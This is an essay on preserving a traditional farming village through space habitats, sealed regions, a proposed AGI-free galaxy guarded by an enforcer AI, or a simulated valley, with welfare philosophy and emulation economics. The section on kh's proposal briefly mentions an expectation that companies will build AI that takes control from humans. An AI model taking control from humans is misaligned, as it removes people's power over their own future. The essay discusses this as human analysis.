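Biosphere 2, a glass complex covering 1.3 hectares in the Arizona desert, was the most ambitious attempt to seal people in with everything they needed. Eight people lived there from September 1991 to September 1993. They worked very hard to grow about four fifths of their food on roughly a fifth of a hectare, and all of them lost weight. Over sixteen months the oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, and managers eventually pumped more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming the oxygen, but the cause was hard to find because the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they gave off. Most of the vertebrate species died out, as did the insects meant to pollinate the crops. The crew split into two groups of four that barely spoke to each other. A second crew entered in 1994 and left after six months during a fight over the project's management.

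A habitat kilometres long would have much more air per person, so problems would develop more slowly. Smaller, simpler systems have also done better since Biosphere 2. Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing supported rotating crews of four for 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and its operators reported recycling about 98% of the material inside. But Biosphere 2 failed in a way its designers had not foreseen, and people a few metres away rescued its crew.

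The villagers' own skills would not have helped them, because a horse farmer doesn't learn from his grandfather why the oxygen is falling. Either some villagers become atmospheric chemists, which changes the village, or an operator looks after the air and the village depends on somebody who doesn't share its way of life.

### Long confinement on Earth

Crews who winter at Antarctic stations can be cut off for most of a year. In 2008, Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed decades of research on these crews. Poor sleep, irritability and low mood were common, and about 5% of winterers had symptoms serious enough for a psychiatric diagnosis. Many also said afterwards that the experience had done them good.

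The longest isolation trial of its kind, Mars-500, shut six men in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that the men moved about less and less as the months passed. One reported symptoms of depression in nearly every week of the mission, and two others accounted for 85% of the conflicts the men reported. Conflicts with mission control were about five times as common as conflicts within the crew. Two of the six had no notable trouble.

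Isolation also changes habits quickly. Jonathan Harrington and colleagues recorded the speech of eleven people before and during a winter at a British Antarctic station. Within months their vowels had become more alike, and they had begun to pronounce one vowel in a new way. The changes were tiny and unintended, but they suggest that a community's habits keep changing after it is sealed off. After ten generations, the village would probably have customs that its founders would not recognise.

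We can learn little from these studies about a community's third generation. Antarctic crews are adult volunteers whom psychologists have screened, and they know when they are going home. A few families with children have lived at Argentina's Esperanza base, but they rotate out. People born in a habitat would never have lived on Earth, so they would not feel cut off from it in the same way. A 520-day trial can't show whether that would make confinement easier or harder.

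### Sealing off a region

A region of a planet avoids most of these problems, because the planet supplies air and water and the village can be as large as the land allows. The difficulty is keeping the border closed. North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal is about as close to a sealed region as exists today. Its people, who probably number between a few dozen and a few hundred, drive off visitors, and the Indian government forbids anyone to approach. Even there, isolation depends on the continued goodwill of a much more powerful state, and a new material still got in when a cargo ship ran aground in 1981 and the islanders took iron from the wreck for their arrowheads.

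Over thousands of years, the outside world may produce things far harder to keep out than iron. One response is to restrict technology across the whole planet. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. imagined an Earth where humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years because nobody uploads minds and highly capable AI is either never developed or banned by governments. H.F. added a note in January 2024 abandoning the idea, having concluded that permanently halting technological progress was unrealistic. The alternative is to let the outside world develop freely and have something very powerful guard the border.

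### A galaxy without advanced AI

The largest sealed region anyone has proposed is a galaxy, in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a note by kh, a user of the forum LessWrong. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. kh asks anyone who starts this rapid self-improvement to ensure that everyone now alive can choose to live in a world without AGI.

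kh suggests that people who want to live much as humans did before AGI could move to a galaxy so far from all other intelligent activity that, because the universe is expanding, light from that activity would never reach them. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its people probably could not observe anything outside it. The migrants might have to spend a very long time in suspended sleep before waking up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Many of the people who now run hospitals and courts might have stayed behind, so somebody would have to work out how similar institutions could function without them.

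One kind of AI would remain in this "AGI-free" galaxy, to stop anyone building more. It would take no other part in human life, but it would have to be extremely capable to stay ahead of the inhabitants forever. It would also have to decide what the ban covers, such as whether people may add machine parts to their brains one at a time until the parts do most of the thinking. kh would like humans to be able to become much more intelligent, slowly and carefully, but doubts that anyone can write a rule in advance that permits this and still bans AI. The AI would therefore have to interpret a vague instruction sensibly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another essay on the future under superintelligent AI, points out that people obey the laws of physics in every detail without physics coercing their will. An AI that only enforced a ban might be similarly unobtrusive, although unlike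 physics it would have a great deal of discretion over what to forbid.

The choice to move must be free of manipulation. Existing AI should influence people's thinking as little as possible before they decide, and if it has already manipulated them, somebody should undo the effects as far as possible. Ideally, kh writes, one would ask each person as they were before AGI, which would be possible only if somebody had saved or could reconstruct that earlier version.

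After that, outsiders would do nothing, even if the inhabitants wasted the galaxy's resources, were about to kill themselves with engineered germs, became fascist or tortured on a vast scale. This is the hardest part of the proposal to accept, especially since many of the victims would have been born there and never chosen to live there. But it follows from sealing the galaxy completely, because outsiders who could see a massacre and stop it could also interfere for worse reasons.

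kh offers many variants:

- The ban could last for 100 or 1,000 years, which would make it easier to define and leave the inhabitants free to reconsider later.
- Each person could split into two copies, one of whom would go while the other stayed.
- The AI could do some limited extra work, such as making death largely optional, providing textbooks or new technologies at the start, or guarding a democratic system.
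- There could be many such galaxies with different rules, and each person could design the starting state of one and invite copies of their friends.

kh is wary of the extra services, since each would greatly change human life, and thinks people should take time to consider how to live with one change before making the next. That is very close to how the Amish treat a new machine. The democratic guardian also raises a question that kh leaves open, which is what it should do if the inhabitants want a different system.

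The proposal would use only a tiny part of the available resources. It needs one galaxy for all the people who want to leave, and kh estimates that there are around ten reachable galaxies for each living person. kh would also call it a massive failure if each person did not get to decide how to use at least 1/(1,000 × world population) of all reachable resources. At ten galaxies per person, that minimum share is a hundredth of a galaxy, so a hundred people could pool their shares to get a whole one.

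The estimated number of galaxies might be far too high, though. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives about 4 billion reachable galaxies, or about half a galaxy for each of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025. A full galaxy would then take the minimum shares of about 2,000 people. The village of 400 would get a fifth of a galaxy, which is still billions of stars, so the lower estimate makes little difference to whether there are enough resources for the proposal.

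A commenter on the note objects that humanity would split into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much contact with AI each person wanted, losing a unity that the commenter considers valuable in itself. The commenter agrees that people need protection from AI they do not want, but would prefer something between perfect isolation and dragging everybody into the future. The copying variant partly addresses this objection, since no one who stayed would lose a friend who left. However, a person's copy could still wake in the sealed galaxy and find that her sister had not sent one. A partial border like the one around an Amish farm would keep more of what the commenter values, but would be much harder to defend for a billion years.

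kh does not expect any of this to happen. By kh's estimate, the probability that each living person ends up with such a share is below 1%, because companies will probably build AI that takes control from humans. kh also accepts that trying to preserve the option would barely improve the chances that runaway AI development goes well. The proposal is mainly a test for people who would trust an AI to improve itself, because it makes them picture something precise and difficult that the AI would have to keep doing for trillions of years.

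kh wants to protect people's control over their own development, not to preserve the life of the 2020s unchanged. kh's separate note *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* argues that filling the future with happy humans of the present kind would be much worse than letting humans grow into a wild variety of other things. The villagers want their grandchildren to plough with horses, and a galaxy in which humanity slowly became superintelligent would not give them that.

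### What it would take to compute the valley

Suppose the village grows to 1,000 people before it moves into the simulated valley. Cold Takes cites a report whose best guess is that matching the input and output of one human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a high estimate of 10²². In 2021, a computer costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ per second. The table gives the village's computing cost at that price.

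| | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10¹⁵ per second | 10²² per second |
| 1,000 people | 10¹⁸ per second | 10²⁵ per second |
| Hardware for 1,000 people | About $100 million | About $1 quadrillion |
| 1,000 people at a thousandth of normal speed | 10¹⁵ per second | 10²² per second |

The best guess is that running the village would take about as much computing power as one of today's largest scientific supercomputers has. On the high estimate, it would take far more than all the computers on Earth have, and would cost roughly nine years of the world's economic output. At a thousandth of normal speed, the village would need no more operations per second than one person at full speed.

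Both figures could be too low for an emulation, since they cover only a brain's inputs and outputs. They also leave out computer memory. The simplified mouse brain from the 2025 survey needed one or two terabytes, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. If memory grows in proportion, each villager needs over a thousand terabytes, which would take several thousand of today's best chips to hold. A village run slowly could keep most of this on cheap disks, because there would be time to fetch it.

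The valley itself would also have to be simulated. Cold Takes says that a virtual environment could be quite simple, but it is describing one where people can talk, read and type, and farmers would need more. One modern graphics card, at around 10¹⁴ operations per second, can draw a fairly convincing landscape for one player. A thousand villagers looking in different directions would need about 10¹⁷ operations per second, a tenth of the best guess for their brains. The soil could take far less computation. If a program tracked each square metre of 20 square kilometres separately and spent a thousand operations per second on each, the total would be only 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second.

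A simulated farm built on simplified rules would contain only what its designers knew about soil. Nobody could compute a field molecule by molecule, since a single spadeful contains more than 10²⁵ atoms. A villager who found that beans improved the next year's wheat would have found a rule that a designer wrote. A new blight would appear only if the designers included one, or included enough biology for one to evolve. Farming has always partly involved learning things nobody knew, and a simulation this simple would leave little to discover after a few generations.

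The horses are harder to simulate than the soil. A horse that moves like an animated character would take little computation, but a man who had worked with horses all his life would probably notice the difference. A convincing horse might need an emulated horse brain, and then the valley would contain animals that could perhaps suffer.

The harvest also wouldn't pay for the computers. In a habitat or a sealed region, a village that farms well feeds itself. Digital farmers in the simulated valley would have to cover their running costs by working for the outside world or living on a fund that somebody had set up, so farming would occupy their time without keeping them alive.

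### Is it still farming if nobody can go hungry?

According to Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, digital people could be free from hunger, disease and violence if they, or somebody who looked out for them, controlled their environment. A programmer could make physical violence impossible by never transmitting the signals that correspond to a punch. Digital people and their surroundings would not have to age or wear out.

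Ending ageing might change the village more than ending hunger would. A way of life passes from old to young, but if no one died, the same blacksmith could run the forge for a thousand years. The craft would last only because he did, and his apprentice might never take over. Resetting the village to the same spring every thirty years raises a related doubt, because it would keep everything as it was without anyone handing anything on.

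Even if simulated wheat is real wheat, ploughing might no longer be farming if the villagers get bread whether or not they plough. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and their ploughing would fit that definition. A game need not be trivial. People in Japan still practise archery with great seriousness, centuries after soldiers stopped needing bows. But the warriors' way of life that archery belonged to did not survive. The villagers might likewise go on ploughing beautifully but lose the grain store, the duty to help a neighbour whose crop has failed, and most of the reason for a harvest feast.

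Farming does not require the risk of hunger, however. A farmer in a rich country whose crop fails can still buy bread, but he may lose his savings or his land, and that risk is enough to make him careful. In the valley, something the villagers care about must depend on how well they farm. A bad harvest could mean a poor feast, or a debt of labour to the households that did better, without any child going hungry. Most of the incentive to learn and teach would survive, and so would much of the meeting's business.

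Some things would be lost in a controlled environment. Praying for rain may not feel the same when everybody knows the weather is controlled. The villagers' grandparents were proud of surviving bad winters, and the villagers would have none to survive. But their grandparents would surely have accepted food if somebody had offered it, and it is hard to see why the villagers should starve to preserve the memory of their grandparents' courage.

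If the villagers do want real hardship, they will find it difficult to keep. They might vote for it in a good year, then vote to switch it off in the first famine. Knowing they could end the hardship this way, they would take less care over the grain store. They could ask the operator to ignore such votes, but then the operator would be letting people starve while they begged it to stop. Unlike a drought on Earth, a drought in the valley would happen because somebody decided to cause it, or at least decided not to end it.

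Living in a biological body doesn't avoid this problem. In O'Neill's cylinders, mirrors control the sunlight, so the habitat's engineers would be responsible for a failed summer, just as a simulation's programmers would. In a region of an ordinary planet, nobody would control the weather, but if crops failed, outsiders with plenty of grain would have to decide whether to send it across the border.

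## Is life in a simulated world good for the person who lives it?

A way of life could survive in the simulated valley and still be bad for the people living it. A woman there might sow, marry and keep every feast day as her grandmother did, while her cousin in the space habitat thinks she is wasting her life on things that aren't real. Whether he is right depends on what determines well-being, the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it. Suppose she is conscious, so she can enjoy or dislike her experiences.

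### Three theories of well-being

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. Friends and knowledge are good for her only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. On this view, a simulated life is as good for her as it feels. If the woman enjoys the valley as much as she would have enjoyed the habitat, she is equally well off in either, even if she doesn't know she is in a simulation.

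According to the desire theory, a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Her desires must actually come true, not just seem to her to have come true. A mother who wants her son to be safe does worse if he has drowned at sea, even if she never finds out. The valley would suit someone who wants to farm among her neighbours, but not someone who wants to farm the same soil his grandfather farmed. Many versions of the theory count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed.

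Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The lists vary, but most include pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom. To judge life in the valley, we would have to ask of each item whether the villagers could have the real thing.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). You float in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences in advance from a large library, and once inside, you don't know you are in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so you don't have to stay out for their sake. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in.

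1. Life in the machine would be more pleasant than life outside it.
2. Even when told to ignore their duties to others, most reasonable people would choose life outside.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them in itself, and not only because of how it feels.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

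The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument has to appeal to the best explanation because what is good for people doesn't follow logically from what most of them prefer. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't making a mistake. This leaves the argument open to rival explanations. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) lists objections to steps 2 and 3, namely that fewer people refuse when distracting details are removed from the story, and that people's answers change when they are told they already live in the machine.

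Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects that Nozick's thought experiment assumes the desire theory of welfare, so it cannot help anyone choose between theories of welfare. But a preference can be evidence that something is good without being what makes it good. Nozick wrote in 1989 that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", which puts him closer to an objective list theory.

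The experience machine is also a problem for the desire theory, because a minority of people would like to plug in, and the theory implies that the machine would be good for them. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) therefore questions the common view that only hedonists need to worry about the thought experiment.

### What people choose when asked

For decades, philosophers mostly assumed that readers would refuse to enter the experience machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would. Experiments on non-philosophers have had more mixed results.

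De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine, and to say whether they would disconnect. He told one group nothing about life outside the machine, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

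Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original story on students and then changed it in stages. The final version is about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. He had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must now live in one or the other permanently, and the students were asked which would be better for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but told participants that he would be equally happy either way.

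In the conference slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked people about a machine that holds only one person. Some participants also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach whatever the participants chose.

| Experiment | Participants | Alternative to reality | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, first study | 79 students | Nozick's machine | 84% |
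| De Brigard | 24 students | Staying in the machine, with no description of life outside | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Staying in the machine, with prison outside | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Staying in the machine, with wealth in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Weijers, first study | About 80 students | A machine where Boris would be happier | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 online workers | A machine where Boris would be equally happy | 90% |
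| Weijers, second study | 140 online workers | A one-person machine | 58% |
| Weijers, second study | 101 online workers | A one-person machine, with family and friends already in theirs | 32% |

De Brigard's percentages come from The Chronicle of Higher Education. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the result of reversing the choice, but that figure applies only to the prison version, in which it is unsurprising that people would choose to stay.

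De Brigard concludes that people dislike abandoning the life they have been living, whether it is virtual or real. Status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are, would explain why 84% of students would stay in reality if they started there, while only about half would leave a machine for it. The comparison is rough, because the students came from different places and one student in a group of 24 counts for four percentage points. But a larger study by Basil Smith had a similar result. He asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question, stressing that leaving would mean starting life afresh, and 71% chose to stay in the machine.

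Attachment to the familiar doesn't fully explain why people prefer real life to a simulated one. It should have led De Brigard's students to stay in the machine, yet 54% of those told only that life outside was real said they would give up the only life they had known. Nor does it explain Rowland's result, since Boris was equally used to both lives. Of the eight people who chose the machine for him, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought he would be safer or happier there.

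Rowland offered no box for "equally good", which is the answer a hedonist would want. He replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said they would have ticked such a box. Weijers and Nicholls's "freebie problem" is harder to answer. In Rowland's version, Boris gives up no pleasure by living in reality, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality is good in itself should choose it for him. The result suggests that people give reality some weight, but not how much. The version in which Boris would be happier in the machine suggests that many would trade reality for enough pleasure. Rowland accepts this, and points out that it is consistent to value both but pleasure more.

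The last row of the table is the most relevant to the village. The share choosing the machine rose from 42% to 68% when participants had already lost their family and friends. Much of what looks like attachment to reality, or to the status quo, may therefore be attachment to particular people. This doesn't seem to be a bias, since wanting to stay with one's sister is a good reason to stay. If the whole village moved to the valley together, this reason for refusing would mostly disappear.

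### How a shared world differs from the machine

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine, and two of them have little force against the valley.

Nozick argued that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. In the tank you only seem to write the novel. But a man in the valley who persuades the meeting of households to forgive a debt has persuaded real people, and the debtor is really relieved. People also want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick thought that somebody who had been in the tank for years was not brave, kind or any other kind of person. The villagers can be brave and kind. A man who wants his place at a feast but gives it to his neighbour, who enjoys it, is kind.

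Nozick's remaining reason is that the machine limits people to a man-made reality, no deeper than what people can construct. This does apply to the valley, where the simplified soil would soon leave little to discover. But a villager could still prove a new theorem or find out what her neighbours are like, and the designers invented neither. Cogburn and Silcox (2014), in *Against brain-in-a-vatism*, argue that critics of virtual reality underestimate what it could add to human knowledge. Virtual reality could teach people a great deal about themselves.

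In 1989 Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone a coordinated piece of the same illusion. He found this less objectionable but still objectionable, because people want their world to be actual as well as shared. He also thought that people on the machine would make no real choices. The villagers do make choices, so only the first of these two objections applies to them.

Weijers's students do not seem to have cared much whether Boris would make real choices. In an early version of the study, they read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% recommended the machine. In the later version, people in the machine only felt as if they made decisions, and 55% still recommended it. Different students took part each time, so the small gap may mean nothing. The students may have been wrong about what is good for Boris, or they may have skimmed over one sentence in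 a long story. Either way, the result does not support Nozick's view that choice is a large part of what the machine lacks.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. These users know they are in a virtual world and spend their time with other people, so their situation is much more like the valley than the machine. Second Life is therefore some evidence that a shared virtual life can be worthwhile, but very little evidence that reality doesn't matter.

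### Are virtual things real?

Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. A virtual plough cuts a furrow in the virtual field and changes where the wheat comes up. Data structures cause these effects, and they exist physically as patterns of charge in a computer. So the plough is a data structure, which is as real as anything else in the world.

This doesn't make it a real plough. Chalmers accepts that only some virtual things are genuine examples of their kind. A virtual calculator is a calculator, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. A song or a promise made in the valley would be a real song or promise. Virtual wheat would be a real thing, but it would not be real wheat if wheat has to be a plant.

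Other philosophers hold that virtual objects are fictions. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argued in 2019 that virtual objects work like props in a game of make-believe. A child's toy lorry is a real piece of plastic, but the lorry it represents exists only in the game. In the same way, the data in the computer are real, but they only help people imagine the virtual plough.

The comparison fits a visitor with a headset better than a child born in the valley, who isn't pretending when she picks up a plough. In an earlier essay on *The Matrix*, Chalmers argued that people who had always lived in a simulation would be right about most everyday matters, because their words would refer to the digital things around them. The child is right when she says there is bread on the table, because the sort of thing she has always called bread is there.

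The dispute over whether simulated objects are real matters less for well-being than one might expect. Even if the simulated plough is a fiction, the people using it are real, and so are their friendships and the hours they spend learning to plough straight. A chess grandmaster's skill is likewise real, even though the pieces represent kings and bishops that do not exist.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher defends a virtual utopia for a future in which machines do most of the necessary work. He counts an activity as virtual if its stakes are low, meaning that nobody's survival depends on the outcome, whether or not it involves computers. People would fill their lives with games, a category in which he includes demanding crafts. Danaher answers Nozick's worries by pointing out that the players would know they were playing, make their own moves and develop real skills and friendships.

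Anyone who values achievement partly for its results will think that a life made up entirely of games lacks an important good. A doctor who cures a patient, for example, has achieved something that a chess champion has not, because the patient would otherwise have died. The villagers could still achieve some results that matter to other people, for example by teaching a child or helping a friend through grief.

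### What does it cost not to know?

A man who knows the valley is simulated and chooses it anyway loses the least. According to hedonism, his knowledge matters only if it spoils his enjoyment or saves him from a shock later. According to the desire theory, he gets what he wanted, as long as somebody described the place to him accurately. According to an objective list theory, he benefits from understanding his own situation and from having chosen freely. He might still regret the move, as emigrants sometimes do.

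His daughter is born in the valley and grows up knowing that it is simulated. She didn't choose it, but nobody chooses where to be born. If she is happy there, nothing is wrong with her life according to hedonism. The desire theory is harder to apply, because her upbringing shaped what she wants. In a blog essay, *What is Utopia?* (2016), Danaher gives the example of someone who wants to be a dancer only because an overbearing mother drilled it into them. It is doubtful that becoming a dancer would be the best life for that person. He adds that there is no agreement on where ordinary influence becomes manipulation. A reasonable test is whether the daughter would still want to stay after learning a good deal about life elsewhere. If she wouldn't, getting what she now wants does her less good than it seems to.

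The hardest case is an inhabitant who has never been told that his world is simulated. For a hedonist, ignorance isn't bad for him in itself, and an operator who expects the truth to upset him has a reason to keep quiet. Ignorance could still do him great practical harm. He can't prepare for a power failure he doesn't know is possible, and if the secret is kept for a thousand years, he may learn it in a way that hurts him. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives from birth on a television set among actors, and enjoys his life until he notices clues that something is wrong.

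On the desire theory, how much the man loses by living in a simulation depends on what he wants. If Chalmers is right about ordinary words, most of the man's wishes can come true. He wants rain on his barley and a wife who loves him, and he may get both. But he may also want to know how the world began, or to serve the god who made it. If a software company made it, he would fail at something central to his life without ever finding out. Someone with no interest in such questions would lose much less, unless he would have cared had he known the truth.

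His loss is largest on objective-list theories, because he is wrong about the most basic facts of his situation and cannot make an informed decision about whether to leave. Nozick asks whether we would want our children to have happy lives that depended on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire them and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. Few parents would want this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hedonists Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral considerations distort such comparisons, because a life in the real world contributes something to others and we mistake that for a benefit to the person living it. This may explain part of the reaction, but Nozick's example would still be disturbing if the deceived child and the undeceived one did equal good.

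Who is doing the deceiving matters a great deal. The John Templeton Foundation has published a comparison of Truman with an imaginary twin who really lives in a small American town. Truman is wrong about his wife and his best friend as well as about the town. If nobody in the valley knew the truth, the villagers would be wrong about where they lived but right about who loved them. Their lives would be much closer to the twin's than to Truman's. That would change if a few elders knew and kept it from the rest, because the elders would be lying to their own children every day.

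The greatest loss would come from filling the valley with neighbours who feel nothing. A founder who could persuade only 200 people to move might add 800 animated characters to keep the crafts and dances going. A villager could marry one of these characters and be happy for fifty years with a spouse who never loved him. Hedonism implies that his life was no worse for it. Most people would find that very hard to believe, and it seems a stronger reason to doubt hedonism than any concern about whether the wheat is real.

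An operator who wanted to avoid these harms could tell everyone the truth. The case for secrecy is weak even if we consider only the villagers' welfare and set aside whether they have a right to be told. Only hedonism implies that ignorance is harmless in itself, and even a hedonist has to count the risk that the villagers will find out.

### What the village would keep

The good things villagers get from one another would survive the move best. Marriages, friendships, songs, jokes and meetings between households need other people and a way to reach them, and the valley provides both. Family memory would survive too, provided that the villagers after the move were the same people who held those memories before it.

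Skill would survive if the simulation were detailed enough to reward it. A ploughman's craft consists largely of small adjustments to stones, damp and a tired horse. If the designers left those out, his son might become an excellent ploughman in the simulated valley but be unable to plough a field on Earth. He would still have a skill, but a different one from his grandfather's.

The horses are a more serious problem. Many farmers love their animals and believe that the animals care for them in return. The valley's horses could do so only if they were emulated. If they were only animations, a villager who knew it might enjoy working with them but could hardly feel the same about them. A villager who didn't know would be in the same position as the man who married a character.

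Some goods depend on one particular place. A programmer could copy the churchyard exactly, but the villagers' grandparents would not be buried there. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably value a particular thing, not just its good qualities, so something is lost even when the replacement is equally good. Hedonists would count only the villagers' grief, which might fade within a generation. On the desire theory, the villagers who left would lose something, but their grandchildren might never miss it.

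The habitat and a sealed region on another planet would involve the same loss as the simulation. The habitat would have living horses and soil that nobody fully understands, but neither place would have ancestral graves. A villager who cares most about his grandfather's field would lose it under all three offers, so he may do better to stay where he is and pay what the land costs.

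## What do copying, speed and editing do to welfare?

Whoever runs the valley decides how many people live there and how fast they live, as well as what their lives are like. The simplest way to add up the results of these decisions is

total welfare = *N* × *s* × *T* × *w*

where *N* is the number of people, *s* is their running speed, *T* is the outside time and *w* is their average welfare per experienced hour. If *w* is negative, the people have more bad in their lives than good.

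*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes uploads (brain emulations) running on molecular-scale computers at 260 times normal speed. Hanson estimates that each would draw about 16 watts, so a village of 1,000 would use 16 kilowatts, about as much as six electric kettles.

| | People | Running speed | Experienced years per outside year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city | 250,000 | 1 | 250,000 |
| The valley, run fast | 1,000 | 260 | 260,000 |
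| The valley, run slowly | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |

Nobody can build such computers yet. The hardware for the fast valley would cost about $26 billion at 2021 prices, based on the best guess of how much computing power a brain needs.

A machine can hold more experienced years than a city but less welfare. If an hour in the valley were half as good as an hour in the city, the city would have much more welfare. If the villagers were miserable, the machine would produce over a quarter of a million years of misery every calendar year.

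Running people faster also achieves less than it seems to, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, according to *The Age of Em*. With enough memory, a machine that runs 1,000 people at 260 times normal speed could run 260,000 people at normal speed for about the same price. An operator with fixed hardware can run fewer people faster or more people slower, but the number of people multiplied by their speed (*N* × *s*) stays the same.

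The formula assumes that welfare can be added across people. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) notes that few people are strict utilitarians, who judge everything by total welfare, but that most think killing two strangers is roughly twice as bad as killing one. Adding is a reasonable starting point, but philosophers disagree about whether *s* belongs in the formula and how to count *N*.

### Does a faster life contain more welfare?

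If a digital villager running at 260 times normal speed has a toothache for one minute of outside time, she experiences more than four hours of pain. Most people would say that the four hours matter for her welfare, rather than the minute. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) disagrees, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the question as open.

Mogensen first distinguishes how long people believe a pain lasted from how long it felt. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must be part of the experience itself, so he looks at what philosophers think it consists of.

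Drivers report after a crash that time seemed to slow down. Some explain this experience by saying that our thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts seem to move quickly during it.

Others say that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a pain feels longer when it has more frames. Mogensen grants that more frames could be worse if people were briefly unconscious between them, because extra frames would fill the gaps with pain. But then the harm would come from the extra clock time spent in pain. If each frame lasted *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, filling the gaps could make the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times as bad. For it to be a thousand times as bad, we would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives.

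Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more persuasive. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system during her life. After her death, people run exact simulations of this activity at different speeds, one taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Each run feels the same from the inside, so it seems each must contain the same welfare.

Mogensen replies that we cannot say two runs feel the same until we decide which moments to compare. The runs are very different if we match moments by the clock, since one reaches Simone's old age before the other reaches her first birthday. Matching them by what she has experienced so far assumes that experienced time is the right measure. It is also not enough to find some way of matching the moments that makes them all feel alike. A mind with almost no memory could be in constant pain for one second or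 for two. Two seconds would be worse, even though we could pair every moment of the shorter pain with an identical moment of the longer one.

This is a good reply, but measuring welfare by clock time also leads to odd results. In the slow valley, a toothache that a villager experiences as lasting an hour takes nearly six weeks of outside time. Measured by the clock, it would be a thousand times worse than the same toothache at normal speed, though she has the same thoughts and complains the same number of times. Mogensen allows that clock time and experienced time might not matter in themselves, and that something shared by all runs of the same computation may matter instead. That seems the most plausible answer for Simone, and it makes her runs equally good.

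Welfare may also include more than pleasure and pain. A fast villager who brings in 260 harvests and makes a dozen friends in one outside year has done all of that regardless of how we measure her pain, so it is reasonable to keep *s* in the formula.

### Why wages might fall to the cost of a computer

Simulated farming does not pay for the computers, so suppose the villagers also draft contracts for outside firms. Hanson's essay uses the example of a contract lawyer to explain how cheap copying would affect wages.

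1. A digital lawyer will agree to let someone copy her if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living.
2. The copy can start work immediately, without a childhood or a law degree. If it has no money, a lender can pay for its hardware and collect repayments from its wages.
3. As long as a lawyer earns more than a copy costs to run, plus whatever the copy wants for itself, somebody will find it worthwhile to make another.
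4. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls.
5. Most lawyers may refuse to let anyone copy them, but a few who agree can fill the whole market.
6. The wage therefore falls to about the lowest amount that any capable lawyer is willing to live on.

For example, suppose clients spend $500 million a year on contracts regardless of the price, and renting the hardware to run one lawyer costs $2,000 a year.

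| Lawyers | Yearly pay for each | Left after hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| 50,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| 200,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 250,000 | $2,000 | Nothing |

If the lawyer wants her copies to have at least $500 a year to spend, copying stops at 200,000. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would equal the hardware rent, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. If training the original costs $100,000, each of the 200,000 copies' share is only 50 cents.

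An equally good lawyer who wants nothing beyond her running costs would let people copy her until there were 250,000 lawyers, and her copies would take the other lawyer's work. Hanson expects this competition to change which values are common much faster than biological evolution would, because copies inherit their values exactly and investors would look for people with extreme and pliable values. He does not expect workers to become as poor as possible, since some leisure makes them more productive, but they would give up comforts that did not raise their productivity enough to cover the cost.

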